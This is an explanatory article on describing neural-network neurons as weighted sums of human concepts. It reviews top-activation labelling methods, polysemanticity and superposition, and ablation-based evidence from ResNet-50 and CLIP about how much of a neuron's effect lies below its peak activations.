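# Describing individual neurons as weighted sums of human concepts

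## Neurons, activations and one-label descriptions

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of many small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number from the layer before by a learned weight, adds up the products and puts the sum through a simple function, which in many networks replaces negative values with zero. The resulting number is the neuron's activation for that input. Training sets the weights automatically, so nobody decides in advance what a neuron inside the network should respond to. Researchers have to find out afterwards by running inputs through the trained network and recording the activations.

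This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. Researchers have long tended to describe a neuron by a few of the inputs that activate it most, or by one word or phrase that fits those inputs. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, instead proposed a linear explanation, which is a short weighted sum of concepts such as "2.8 × snowmobile + 2.6 × ski". The sum is fitted to the neuron's activations on all inputs, not just the strongest activations. A concept here is a word or phrase that a person or a model can judge to be present in an input or not.

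A convolutional image network slides the same small filter across the whole picture, producing a grid of values that shows where the filter's pattern occurs. This grid is called a channel, and the literature treats each channel as one neuron. Researchers usually average the grid to get a single activation per picture. Taking the maximum instead would give more weight to a small object in one corner. ResNet-50, an image classifier used throughout this literature, has 2,048 channels feeding its final layer.

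The probing dataset is the set of inputs on which researchers record a neuron's activations. For ResNet-50 this is often the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. The validation set holds 50,000 pictures, so the record of one neuron is a list of 50,000 numbers, and a description is an attempt to summarize that list in words. The dataset limits what researchers can find. If a neuron responds to something absent from the pictures, it will look inactive or, worse, seem to represent the most similar thing that does appear in them.

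*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) motivates neuron descriptions on the grounds that understanding a model may help to make it safer and more reliable. It defines the goal as a readable approximation of the function from input to activation, so a description should tell a reader which inputs produce a high activation and which do not. Neuron descriptions also have practical uses. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) used them to find units sensitive to human faces in networks trained on photographs with the faces blurred. They also made a classifier more robust by deleting neurons that responded to printed text that happened to appear with certain classes in training.

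All this assumes that a single neuron is a sensible thing to describe. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) tested that assumption by replacing the 256 channels in one layer of AlexNet, an early image network, with 256 random mixtures of the same channels. The mixing was a rotation, so it lost no information and the network could classify exactly as well as before. But the number of distinct human concepts that matched some unit fell by 80%. Individual neurons in that layer were therefore closer to human concepts than random mixtures of those neurons were.

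### From the strongest inputs to a single label

Describing a unit by what excites it most is a practice older than modern neural networks. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations. The first attempts to do the same for deep networks synthesised the picture. In 2009 Erhan and colleagues adjusted an image's pixels step by step to raise a unit's activation as far as possible. The method needed a carefully chosen starting image, and it showed one ideal stimulus but not how much that stimulus could vary. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, instead displayed the patterns from the training set that activated each channel.

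Researchers came to favor real examples because they are easy to collect and a person can take in a row of photographs at a glance. According to the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), researchers commonly studied a unit through the nine images that activated it most. The survey notes that these nine may reflect only one of many types of feature the unit prefers. It adds that the images can be ambiguous, since a picture of a bird on a branch does not show whether the bird or the branch activates the unit.

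*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the top-activating examples of random mixtures of neurons. They found coherent patterns about as often as they did for individual neurons. This result is in tension with the rotation test, although the two experiments measured different things. Bau and colleagues counted distinct concepts that passed a numerical threshold, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for patterns among the top-activating inputs. At the least, coherent top-activating examples are weak evidence that a neuron has one meaning.

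Looking at pictures also does not scale to thousands of neurons. Between 2017 and 2022, three methods automated the work of turning example images into descriptions.

Network Dissection, the method of Bau and colleagues, relies on human labelling. Its dataset, Broden, marks most of its concepts pixel by pixel: objects, parts, materials and colours, with textures and scenes labelled for whole images. For each neuron, the method finds the threshold that only 0.5% of its values exceed, counting every location in every picture. It enlarges the neuron's grid to the size of the photograph and keeps the regions above the threshold. It then compares those regions with the labelled regions for each concept, using the ratio

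IoU = (area in both regions) / (area in either region),

with both areas summed over the dataset. IoU stands for "intersection over union". A neuron counts as a detector for a concept if the ratio exceeds 0.04, which is a low bar: at that level, 96% of the combined area belongs to one region and not the other. Part of the explanation is arithmetic, since regions that cover so little of the pictures cannot overlap well with a common concept. Bau and colleagues noted that one unit might pass the threshold for several concepts. For their analysis they kept only the top-ranked label.

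The vocabulary of Network Dissection ends where Broden ends. Hernandez and colleagues removed that limit with MILAN, which writes a free-form caption. They represented each neuron by the 15 images that activate it most, with the active regions highlighted, and asked people to describe what the regions had in common. Three people annotated each of about 20,000 neurons from seven networks. Two models trained on these annotations then supply the probabilities in the score

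log p(d | E) − λ log p(d),

where E is the set of 15 images, d is a candidate description and λ is a constant, set to 0.2. The first term rewards a caption that a person would plausibly give to these images. The second penalises a caption that people would give to almost any neuron, and so favours "patches of grass near animals" over "outdoor scenes". Hernandez and colleagues acknowledged that such images do not completely characterise a neuron's function, but argued from earlier work that they carry usable information.

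The third method, CLIP-Dissect, needs no annotations of neurons. It uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. One part of CLIP converts an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a text. Training on a very large number of captioned images makes the two lists more similar when the image and caption match, and more different when they do not. The trained model can then compare any word with any image.

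CLIP's training compares candidates with each other, so when it is used as a classifier, its probabilities over a set of labels add up to one. If a photograph shows a dog in the snow, and "dog" and "snow" are the only labels and fit equally well, each gets one half. SigLIP, a later model with a similar design, is trained by scoring each pairing of text and image separately, so both words can score close to one. Oikarinen and Weng chose SigLIP for their linear explanations because most images contain several concepts.

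*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels a neuron in three steps. First, CLIP scores every probing image against every entry in a list of concepts, by default the 20,000 most common English words. Second, the researcher records the neuron's mean activation on each image. Third, the method picks the word whose scores best match the activations. The result depends heavily on how the match is measured. In the preferred version, the image with the highest activation gets a weight of 0.998, the weights decline evenly to 0.97 for the image with the hundredth-highest activation, and every other image gets zero.

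When Oikarinen and Weng used cosine similarity over all images, their method correctly named 16% of ResNet-50's output neurons, against 95% when it used only the hundred images that activated each neuron most. They attributed the poor result to the weight that cosine similarity gives to images that barely activate the neuron. This comparison has limited generality because it covers only output neurons. Training drives each of these to respond to one named class, so a single label is most likely to be right for them, whereas neurons in the middle of a network have no assigned class. Oikarinen and Weng acknowledged that some neurons may "perform different functions at different activation ranges", and that current methods, including theirs, would mostly miss this.

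These methods have been superseded by ones that use large language models to write the description. MAIA, the best-known agent of this type, can also generate and edit images to test a guess (*Beyond Top Activations*, 2025). The reliance on top activations has persisted. According to *Circuit Insights* (2025), the descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues the internals of language models, come from a procedure based on top-activating text samples. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (March 2026) still listed a focus on highly activating samples as a general weakness of methods that describe neurons in words.

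### Why one neuron may respond to several things

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. Hernandez and colleagues show one that is active for dog faces and for cupcakes, but MILAN's caption leaves out the cupcakes. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires that the activation be large for both concepts and that changing it affect the network's behaviour in connection with both. A neuron that responds strongly to one concept and moderately to another may not meet this definition, but a single label would still misdescribe it.

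Neurons with one clear meaning appear to be a minority, at least in language models. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review a 2023 study in which GPT-4 wrote descriptions for the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. The descriptions closely matched the real activations for a little over 1,000 neurons and failed for the vast majority. In vision, *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a 28% success rate, judged automatically, in a pilot with 100 randomly chosen neurons. Neither result proves that the remaining neurons mix several concepts, since some may follow no pattern a person could name and others may follow one coherent pattern for which people have no word.

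The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition: the network stores more features than it has neurons. (A feature is a property of the input that the network represents.) Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in very small networks. They start from the idea that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If features 1, 2, 3 and so on are present with strengths x₁, x₂, x₃, the activations of the whole layer are

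x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …,

where each W is a list with one entry per neuron. The activation of any one neuron is then a weighted sum of the features, and its weights are the neuron's own entries in those lists.

Two neurons allow only two directions at right angles. Elhage and colleagues trained a two-neuron network on five features. When the features were often present, the network represented the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged their directions like the corners of a pentagon. The directions overlap, so one feature looks slightly like others, but this causes little error because rare features seldom occur together. If one neuron's axis points exactly at the first corner, then by trigonometry its weight is 1 for that feature, about 0.31 for each of the two neighbouring features, and about −0.81 for each of the two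 far ones. The neuron therefore responds to several features, with different strengths and signs, but the first would dominate a list of its strongest inputs.

It is unsettled whether large networks use superposition, which Barez and colleagues still class as a hypothesis for large language models. Superposition produces polysemantic neurons, but Shi and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons do not establish superposition. They can also occur in a network with room to spare, if its features are at right angles to each other but do not line up with its neurons. This dispute matters less for describing a neuron, because the neuron's activation is a weighted sum of features in both cases. The argument for a weighted sum of *concepts* also assumes that features combine by addition and that enough of them match words people have. Both assumptions are open to doubt. Barez and colleagues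 cite a number of features that do not fit the additive picture, and they stress that a network's concepts need not have any natural human description.

Polysemantic neurons have also led many researchers to study directions in activation space instead of neurons. Researchers still have to describe what each direction responds to, since a direction, like a neuron, yields one number per input. The Neuronpedia descriptions mentioned above cover both directions and neurons.

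### A toy neuron

A made-up example, small enough to check by hand, shows what a single label can leave out about a neuron. Suppose a researcher records a neuron's activations on a probing dataset of 20 images, none of which shows both snow and a dog.

| Content of the images | Number of images | Activation on each | Total activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Dogs | 10 | 2 | 20 |
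| Neither | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The top two examples both show snow, so anyone who saw only those would label the neuron "snow". That label is accurate but incomplete, because it covers only two of the 12 images on which the neuron is active. Dogs account for 20 of the 30 units of total activation. Showing more examples would not produce a good single label either, since the top five would contain two pictures of snow and three of dogs, and a person would find little in common among them.

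Write "snow" for a quantity that is 1 when snow is present and 0 otherwise, and "dog" likewise. Then

activation = 5 × snow + 2 × dog

gives the right number for all 20 images. It also predicts an activation of 7 for a dog in the snow, which this dataset cannot confirm. Real neurons are never so clean, although one in ResNet-50 comes close in kind: Oikarinen and Weng found that its high activations go with snow and skiing and its lower ones with dog-like animals.

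The two-thirds is a share of activation, and a neuron's influence on the network's output may not be proportional to its activation. If later layers barely respond to a value of 2 but respond strongly to a value of 5, the label "snow" would cover most of what the neuron contributes to the output.

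## How much of a neuron's effect comes from its strongest inputs

A neuron whose strongest activations all come from pictures of snow may still affect how the network classifies thousands of other pictures. Oikarinen and Weng measured these effects by ablation, which means replacing a neuron's activation with a fixed value, in their case zero. They ablated the channels of ResNet-50 one at a time and recorded how the network's output changed for each picture in the ImageNet validation set.

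### Impact and Top Impact

For a given picture, let C be 1 if the intact network names the right class and 0 if it does not. Let L be the network's loss on that picture, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right class. C′ and L′ are the same two quantities with the neuron set to zero. The impact of the neuron on the picture is then

impact = (ΔAcc − ΔL) / 2,

where

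ΔAcc = (C − C′) / (sum of C over the dataset),

ΔL = (L − L′) / (sum of L over the dataset).

The two sums put accuracy and loss on a common scale, as fractions of the network's total accuracy and loss. Loss has a minus sign because a lower loss is better. A positive impact therefore means the neuron helps the network with this picture, and a negative impact means it does harm.

A made-up example shows how the two parts compare. Suppose the network classifies 40,000 pictures correctly and its losses also sum to 40,000. On one picture, removing the neuron turns a right answer into a wrong one and raises the loss from 0.6 to 0.8. The impact is (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6, in units of 1/40,000. On another picture, the answer stays right and the loss rises from 0.60 to 0.61, for an impact of 0.005. The first impact is 120 times the second. It would still be about 0.5 if the network had been almost undecided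 between two classes and removing the neuron had changed its output only slightly, so a large impact does not always mean that the neuron contributed much.

Top Impact is the share of a neuron's total impact that comes from the inputs with the highest activations. If β is the fraction of inputs included, then

TI(β) = (sum of |impact| over the top fraction β) / (sum of |impact| over all inputs).

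The vertical bars drop the sign so that pictures on which the neuron helps don't cancel those on which it hurts. If every input mattered equally, TI(β) would equal β. Oikarinen and Weng ranked the pictures by the channel's mean activation.

### The ResNet-50 result

The table gives their averages for the first layer of ResNet-50, the last of its four main stages, and all the channels they tested. The final column divides the all-layer figure by β to show how much a picture in the top group matters compared with an average picture.

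| β | Pictures included | First layer | Last stage | All layers | Weight relative to an average picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 15 | 0.054% | 0.319% | 0.258% | 8.6 |
| 0.002 | 100 | 0.319% | 2.007% | 1.522% | 7.6 |
| 0.02 | 1,000 | 2.743% | 13.59% | 10.22% | 5.1 |
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 12.42% | 39.38% | 31.42% | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 25,000 | 55.23% | 84.55% | 77.46% | 1.5 |

The two smallest values of β correspond to the images that MILAN and CLIP-Dissect rely on. Oikarinen and Weng concluded that most inputs matter and that a faithful description has to cover the whole range of activations.

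The percentages for small β are low partly because they cover so few pictures. Fifteen pictures are 0.03% of the dataset, so even if each had a hundred times the impact of an average picture, together they would account for only 3% of the total. Comparing impact per picture is more informative. A top picture has about eight times the impact of an average one, and about 19 times that of an average picture from the lower half of the ranking. The largest share of the total impact, 46%, comes from pictures that rank below the top tenth but above the median.

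A neuron's strongest inputs account for much more of its effect in late layers than in early ones. In the first layer, a picture among the top 15 matters less than twice as much as an average one, probably because channels this early respond to simple patterns, such as edges and colours, that nearly every photograph contains. In the last stage, it matters 10.6 times as much. Because the last stage has more than half of the channels in the average (2,048 of 3,904), the all-layer figures mostly describe late neurons and understate how evenly the effect of early neurons is spread across pictures.

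Top Impact also does not measure how much of a neuron's behavior a description gets right. A label derived from 15 pictures of snow may also fit a thousand more pictures of snow further down the ranking, in which case it would cover far more than 0.258% of the impact. The result shows that lower activations matter to the output, but not whether they have the same meaning as the highest ones.

### Hiding one range of activations at a time

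La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They studied ResNet-18, a smaller network from the same family as ResNet-50, trained to recognise scenes. They used a clustering algorithm to divide each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges, from lowest to highest. They then masked the activations in one range at a time and counted how often the network's prediction changed. For comparison, they repeated the test masking only the top 0.5% of activations, which are the ones Network Dissection uses.

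| Activations masked | Predictions changed |
|---|---|
| Lowest range | 9.7% |
| Second range | 12.9% |
| Third range | 12.3% |
| Fourth range | 11.6% |
| Highest range | 13.8% |
| Top 0.5% only | 12.9% |

La Rosa (2024), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, explains that if the network relied only on the highest activations to recognise a concept, masking them should change many more predictions than masking lower ones. It did not, although masking the lowest range had somewhat less effect than masking the others.

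The test is cruder than Top Impact because it treats each location in a channel's grid separately, so one picture can contribute to all five ranges. The masking probably covered the whole layer at once, since removing part of one channel out of 512 could hardly change an eighth of all predictions. The top 0.5% of activations changed about as many predictions as entire ranges that probably hold many times more values, so each top activation must have a much larger effect. This agrees with the ResNet-50 figures, where strong activations also have more effect individually, but the weaker ones are so numerous that their combined effect is comparable.

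A range can also affect predictions without representing anything recognisable. In 93% of the neurons that La Rosa and colleagues sampled, the best description of the lowest range was a generic one such as "black or blue or grey". Their method produces the same kind of description for untrained networks. Masking that range still changed nearly a tenth of the predictions.

In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) tried to use activation ranges to target interventions in language models. For each concept, such as a news topic, they defined a band around a neuron's average activation on texts about it. Suppressing the neuron only when its activation fell inside the band did less damage to other concepts than suppressing it altogether, by up to 25 percentage points (14 in the largest model, Llama-3.2-3B). Some of this advantage is automatic, because a narrower intervention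 changes fewer activations. But it still damaged the target concept, which suggests that much of the neuron's contribution to that concept came from activations inside the band.

### Contrary evidence from CLIP

In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) found far more concentrated effects. They studied a 12-layer version of the part of CLIP that processes images. This part cuts a picture into patches and keeps a running total of information for each one. In every layer, neurons add to these totals, and units called attention heads move information between patches. A neuron can therefore influence the output through attention heads in later layers, through longer chains of later neurons and heads, or directly.

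Gandelsman and colleagues isolated the part of a neuron's effect that passes through later attention heads, which they call the second-order effect. It is the sum, over patches and heads, of the neuron's activation on a patch times the head's attention to that patch times a fixed direction in CLIP's output. (They later turned these directions into weighted lists of text.) They estimated each neuron's average effect from about 5,000 ImageNet training images, replaced the actual effects with these averages for all the neurons in a layer at once, and measured how well CLIP still classified the ImageNet validation set.

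Replacing each neuron's effect with its average on every picture lowered accuracy most in layers 8 to 10. Keeping the effect on the few pictures where it was largest, and using the average everywhere else, hardly changed accuracy. Replacing the effect only on the 100 pictures where it was largest lowered accuracy substantially. The paper concludes that each neuron's effect is significant for less than 2% of images. The same pattern held in a larger CLIP model and on a second test set of artworks and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

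This test removes thousands of small effects together, so accuracy should have dropped if those effects mattered collectively. On a few example pictures, between 29 and 59 neurons in layer 9, less than 2% of the layer, had an effect above the 98th percentile. In ResNet-50, by contrast, the top 2% of pictures account for only 10% of a neuron's impact, or 14% in the last stage.

### Zero or the mean

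One difference between the two experiments is that Oikarinen and Weng replaced the neuron's contribution with zero, whereas Gandelsman and colleagues replaced it with the mean. A neuron's activation on an input can be written as m + d, where m is its average over the dataset and d is the deviation on this input. If the next layer gives this activation a weight w, setting the activation to zero removes w·m + w·d, whereas setting it to the mean removes only w·d. The term w·m is the same for every input, so it doesn't depend on what the picture shows. But the later layers were trained with it present, and removing it disturbs all inputs alike. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) points out that fixing a neuron at a constant is the same as deleting it and adjusting the next layer's biases.

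*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tests how Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, chooses between two answers to questions about capital cities. Yavuz selected 12 neurons that had a strong effect when set to zero. Zeroing all of them cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 selected neurons' activations with their means, or with their values from other questions, also had almost no effect. These activations were nearly constant, typically deviating from their means by 0.12, against a typical size of 2.53. The model depended on a steady signal from these neurons that carried no detectable information about the question. But in a second experiment, with a larger model and questions that take two steps of reasoning, replacing some neurons' activations with values from another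 question did as much damage as zeroing them.

The value used to replace a component's output can account for most of the measured effect. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes deleting information about the input from inserting false information, which it calls spoofing. Spoofing makes later layers treat the input as a different one or as something unlike anything in training. To minimize it, Li and Janson searched for the constant that does the least damage to the model's predictions. Any constant deletes all the information a component carries about the input, so any extra damage from using zero or the mean must be spoofing. In GPT-2, on sentences where the model has to work out which person receives an object, the best constant did only 11% as much damage as zero for the median component, and 33% as much as the mean. Most of the damage from zero ablation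 there was therefore spoofing. The components were attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, so the exact figures may not carry over to single neurons.

Ablating a neuron to its mean can also do more damage than ablating it to zero. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that ablating to zero did significantly less damage in convolutional image networks, the family that includes ResNet-50. This can happen when a neuron is usually inactive, because its normal value is then zero and its mean is not.

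The toy neuron described earlier, with activations of 5 for snow, 2 for dogs and 0 for everything else, illustrates both cases. The table shows the share of total impact from each group of pictures, first for the original neuron and then for one that always outputs 1 more. It assumes that the effect on the output is proportional to the change in activation.

| Neuron | Replacement | Snow (2 pictures) | Dogs (10) | Neither (8) |
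|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Zero | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| Original | Mean (1.5) | 29% | 21% | 50% |
| With 1 added | Zero | 24% | 60% | 16% |
| With 1 added | Mean (2.5) | 29% | 21% | 50% |

Adding a constant spreads the zero-ablation impact over all the pictures and lowers the share of the top two from 33% to 24%. The constant doesn't affect mean ablation, but mean ablation distorts the shares by attributing half of the impact to pictures that show neither snow nor dogs, because it raises the activation on them to a value the neuron never has.

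Real neurons in ResNet-50 have something like the added constant. Oikarinen and Weng's linear explanations of last-stage neurons include a constant term, the predicted activation when none of the named concepts is present. It is mostly between 0.4 and 0.55, while the highest activations are around 6 to 8. For one of these neurons, only a tenth of the pictures produce an activation above 1.13, so for a typical picture the constant would be a large part of what zero ablation removes. Oikarinen and Weng used the mean rather than zero as the baseline when they scored their descriptions.

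### Why the two results may differ

Neither team tested why ResNet-50 and CLIP give such different results, so any explanation has to be inferred from their methods. The constant contribution probably explains part of the difference, but it cannot explain all of it. The total amount by which some activations exceed the mean equals the total amount by which the others fall below it. If a neuron's effect is proportional to the change in its activation, images with above-average activations therefore cannot account for more than half of the total effect under mean ablation. Switching from zero ablation to mean ablation would not by itself confine a neuron's effect to 2% of the images.

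Using absolute values probably matters more. Suppose removing a neuron changes the loss by 0.1 on each of 1,000 pictures and by 0.005 on each of the other 49,000. The 1,000 pictures are each affected 20 times as strongly, but they account for only 29% of the summed impact. Accuracy, which Gandelsman and colleagues used, would depend almost entirely on them, because a change of 0.005 in the loss rarely alters an answer. Top Impact adds up every small disturbance, including those that would cancel out across pictures or across neurons. These disturbances matter for predicting the exact output, but much less for finding out which decisions a neuron influences.

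Oikarinen and Weng ranked the pictures by activation, whereas Gandelsman and colleagues selected those on which the neuron's effect was largest. Ranking by effect always makes the effect look more concentrated unless the two orders agree, and they may not agree well. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) reports that in the late layers of a vision transformer, the type of network that CLIP uses here, the components that drive a classification are increasingly not the most active ones. So the CLIP result does not show that the top-activating examples are the 2% that matter.

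Another weakness of ablating one neuron at a time is that the rest of the network can compensate. Gandelsman and colleagues saw signs of this in layer 9 of CLIP. Accuracy was 52.3% when they replaced the neurons' activations with means and let all later layers respond, but 29.6% when they replaced only the contributions that pass through later attention heads. They attribute the difference to self-repair, in which later parts of a network make up for a missing component. If ResNet-50 does something similar, ablating one of several neurons that share a concept would understate its importance on the pictures that activate it most. However, the CLIP measurement ignores a neuron's effects through later neurons and on attention weights, and these effects could be broad.

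Finally, the models themselves may differ, since training on captions could favour more specialised neurons than training on 1,000 classes.

Running both measurements on the same networks would separate these explanations. In ResNet-50, one could keep each last-stage channel's true activation on the 2% of pictures where its effect is largest and substitute its mean on the rest. Accuracy would then be measured with all the channels in the stage treated this way at once. If accuracy changed little, the effects in ResNet-50 would be about as sparse as in CLIP, and the gap would come from the way Top Impact is calculated. A large drop would mean that the networks themselves differ. One could also compute Top Impact for single CLIP neurons, using zero, the mean and Li and Janson's best constant as replacement values, and ranking the pictures once by activation and once by effect.

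## What a neuron responds to below its peak

In ResNet-50, most of a neuron's measured effect on the output comes from pictures outside the small group that activates it most. A label based on that group could still cover the other pictures if a weaker activation meant less of the same thing, such as a smaller patch of snow. But for some neurons, the weaker activations come from something else, and for others it is hard to find any pattern in them.

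### Two neurons in ResNet-50

Oikarinen and Weng use area charts to compare activation levels. They divide the range from zero to the neuron's highest activation into eight equal buckets and sort the pictures into them. For each bucket, they calculate the share of pictures that belongs to each ImageNet class, or to a broader category covering several classes, such as "bird". The chart shows these shares as coloured bands that widen or narrow as activation rises.

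The chart for neuron 136, in the last stage of the network, shows snow and skiing at high activations and dog-like animals at lower ones. No single label would cover both, and the existing methods that Oikarinen and Weng tried on this neuron described the snow but missed the dogs. Neuron 140 responds mostly to birds, but to different kinds at different activation levels. The label "bird" would fit it, although it wouldn't specify which birds activate it most. Oikarinen and Weng also cite two 2023 studies showing that explanations based on the examples that activate a neuron most are easy to distort.

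The buckets are equally wide but hold different numbers of pictures. The last-stage neuron mentioned earlier exceeds 1.13 on only a tenth of the 50,000 pictures. Its lowest two buckets would reach to about 1.5 or higher, so they would hold at least 45,000 pictures. The top bucket may hold only a handful, and if it holds ten, a single picture changes a share by ten percentage points. A band of the same thickness can therefore represent a few pictures at one end of the chart and thousands at the other.

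The lower buckets are based on more data, but a category's share of a bucket means little unless it is compared with that category's share of the whole dataset. About an eighth of ImageNet's classes are dogs or their wild relatives, so dog-like animals would make up about an eighth of any bucket even if they had no effect on the neuron. Only a share well above that suggests that the neuron responds to dogs.

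The chart also assigns each picture a single class. A husky standing in snow counts as a dog and not as snow, and pictures in ImageNet's dog sled class usually contain both. Some of neuron 136's apparent response to dogs could therefore be a weak response to the snow around them. Comparing dogs photographed in snow with dogs photographed indoors would test this. Oikarinen and Weng present the two neurons as illustrations, so these examples don't show how common either pattern is.

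### Patterns across the activation range

La Rosa and colleagues looked for general patterns in 128 randomly chosen neurons. They searched for the combination of up to three concepts from a labelled dataset that best described each of the five activation ranges. They call a range unspecialized if its best description is generic, like the earlier example "black or blue or grey". Higher ranges had more specific descriptions.

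The table gives the share of unspecialized ranges in two networks. It also gives the average IoU (the overlap score from Network Dissection) between the description and the activations in ResNet-18.

| Activation range | ResNet-18, unspecialized | ResNet-18, average IoU | DenseNet-161, unspecialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 93% | 0.27 | 5% |
| Second | 37% | 0.15 | 60% |
| Third | 1% | 0.12 | 95% |
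| Fourth | 0% | 0.10 | 30% |
| Highest | 0% | 0.09 | 5% |

The ResNet-18 layer in the study replaces negative values with zero, so its lowest range of activations lies just above zero. The DenseNet-161 layer does not, so its activations can be negative, and values near zero fall in the middle range. Generic descriptions appear in that middle range, so they go with activations near zero rather than with low activations in general. Strongly negative activations in DenseNet-161 usually had specific descriptions too.

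IoU alone is a misleading way to compare the five ranges in ResNet-18, because large regions overlap by chance. The lowest range has the highest IoU, but that doesn't show it is the best explained. Suppose a description covers half of the total picture area and an unrelated activation range covers a third. They share a sixth of the area and together cover two-thirds, for an IoU of 0.25. Two unrelated regions that each cover 2% would have an IoU of only about 0.01. A score of 0.09 for a small, specific concept can therefore be better evidence than 0.27 for "black or blue or grey".

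In untrained networks, the method gives such generic descriptions for all five ranges, because the search always returns its best match, even when that match is poor. A description is evidence that a neuron has learned something only if it differs from what the search returns for neurons that have learned nothing, and for most neurons the description of the lowest range does not. Anyone who assigned a meaning to every weak activation would partly be describing the search method and the dataset. The lowest range could still carry information that the dataset has no label for, but its descriptions are not evidence that it does.

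La Rosa and colleagues observed progressive specialization above the unspecialized range, in which descriptions move from general concepts, such as buildings or sky, to particular objects as the activation rises. Neuron 455 in ResNet-18 responds to streets at several activation levels, in more and more specific settings. One broad label covers most of its behavior, as with the bird neuron in ResNet-50. Neuron 368 is more like neuron 136, since its descriptions at different levels include windmills, closets and amusement parks.

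The same progression appears within single pictures, where lower activations often cover the surroundings of the object that causes the highest ones. Some of this may be a side effect of how convolutional networks work. Neighbouring positions in a channel's grid draw on overlapping parts of the picture, so the activation fades gradually around an object instead of stopping at its edge. Enlarging the coarse grid to the size of the picture can add more intermediate values. "Sky" may therefore be the best description of a middle range because sky often borders the object, not because sky itself activates the neuron.

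La Rosa and colleagues read the descriptions and judged that about 85% of the 128 neurons respond to unrelated concepts at some level of activation. The other 15% respond to related concepts at every level. They compare this with a 2020 study by Mu and Andreas, which looked only at the highest activations and found unrelated concepts in 31% of neurons. Some increase is inevitable, because five descriptions offer more chances of a mismatch than one. If each range independently had a 31% chance of mixing unrelated concepts, 84% of neurons (1 − 0.69⁵) would do so in at least one range. Lower activations may therefore be no more mixed than the highest ones. La Rosa and colleagues treat the 85% figure as a rough indication because the judgements are subjective.

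### How well people predict weaker activations

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether people who have seen a neuron's top examples can predict its response to other pictures. In each trial, a participant saw nine pictures that strongly activate a neuron and nine from the opposite end of its range, and had to choose which of two new pictures activates the neuron more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The experiment covered 767 neurons from nine image networks, including ResNet-50, with about 30 people judging each neuron. Of more than 130,000 responses, 76,000 passed the quality checks.

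In the main experiment, the new pictures also activated the neuron very strongly. Of the roughly 1.28 million pictures in ImageNet's training set, the 180 that activated each neuron most strongly formed the pool of reference examples, and the next 20 were the pictures to be identified. Participants chose correctly about 80% of the time.

Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task harder for two of the networks, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on captioned images. They took the new pictures from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the neuron's activations, and from correspondingly less extreme positions at the low end, but kept the reference pictures as extreme as before. Accuracy dropped sharply at the 99th percentile and fell further at the 95th and 85th. Even at the 99th percentile, about 12,800 training pictures activate the neuron more strongly. Neurons that people understood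 well in the easy version were not necessarily predictable in the harder ones.

A change of meaning below the peak would produce this drop in accuracy. For example, someone who had seen only snow in neuron 136's top examples would have no reason to choose a picture of a dog. But accuracy would probably fall somewhat even for a neuron with one meaning, because the two new pictures differ less in activation and the concept may be small or partly hidden in the picture that activates the neuron more.

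To check whether the harder task was unfair, Zimmermann and colleagues plotted the activations of 15 neurons from another network, GoogLeNet. Each plot showed a single smooth hump, with no separate peak for the strongest pictures. They inferred that less extreme pictures probably activate a neuron for similar reasons. The inference is weak, since several concepts with overlapping ranges of activation can also add up to a smooth hump. Either way, nine top examples were not enough for people to predict the neuron's behaviour even slightly below its extreme.

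*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024; revised March 2026) identified a weakness in the easy version of the test. If a neuron's strongest pictures show fish and its weakest show dogs, participants can sort the new pictures by animal without noticing that the neuron responds to, say, scales. To reduce this problem, the researchers chose weakly activating reference pictures from the same or related classes as the strongly activating ones. Accuracy for ResNet-50 neurons was 76.2% with this control and 78.8% without it, so most of the original result held, although Colin and colleagues believe the control worked only partially. They did not retest less extreme pictures.

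They also compared each neuron with a direction in activation space learned from the pictures that activate the neuron most. With the same control, people's accuracy rose to 85.1% for these directions. This suggests that even a neuron's strongest activations often mix several patterns.

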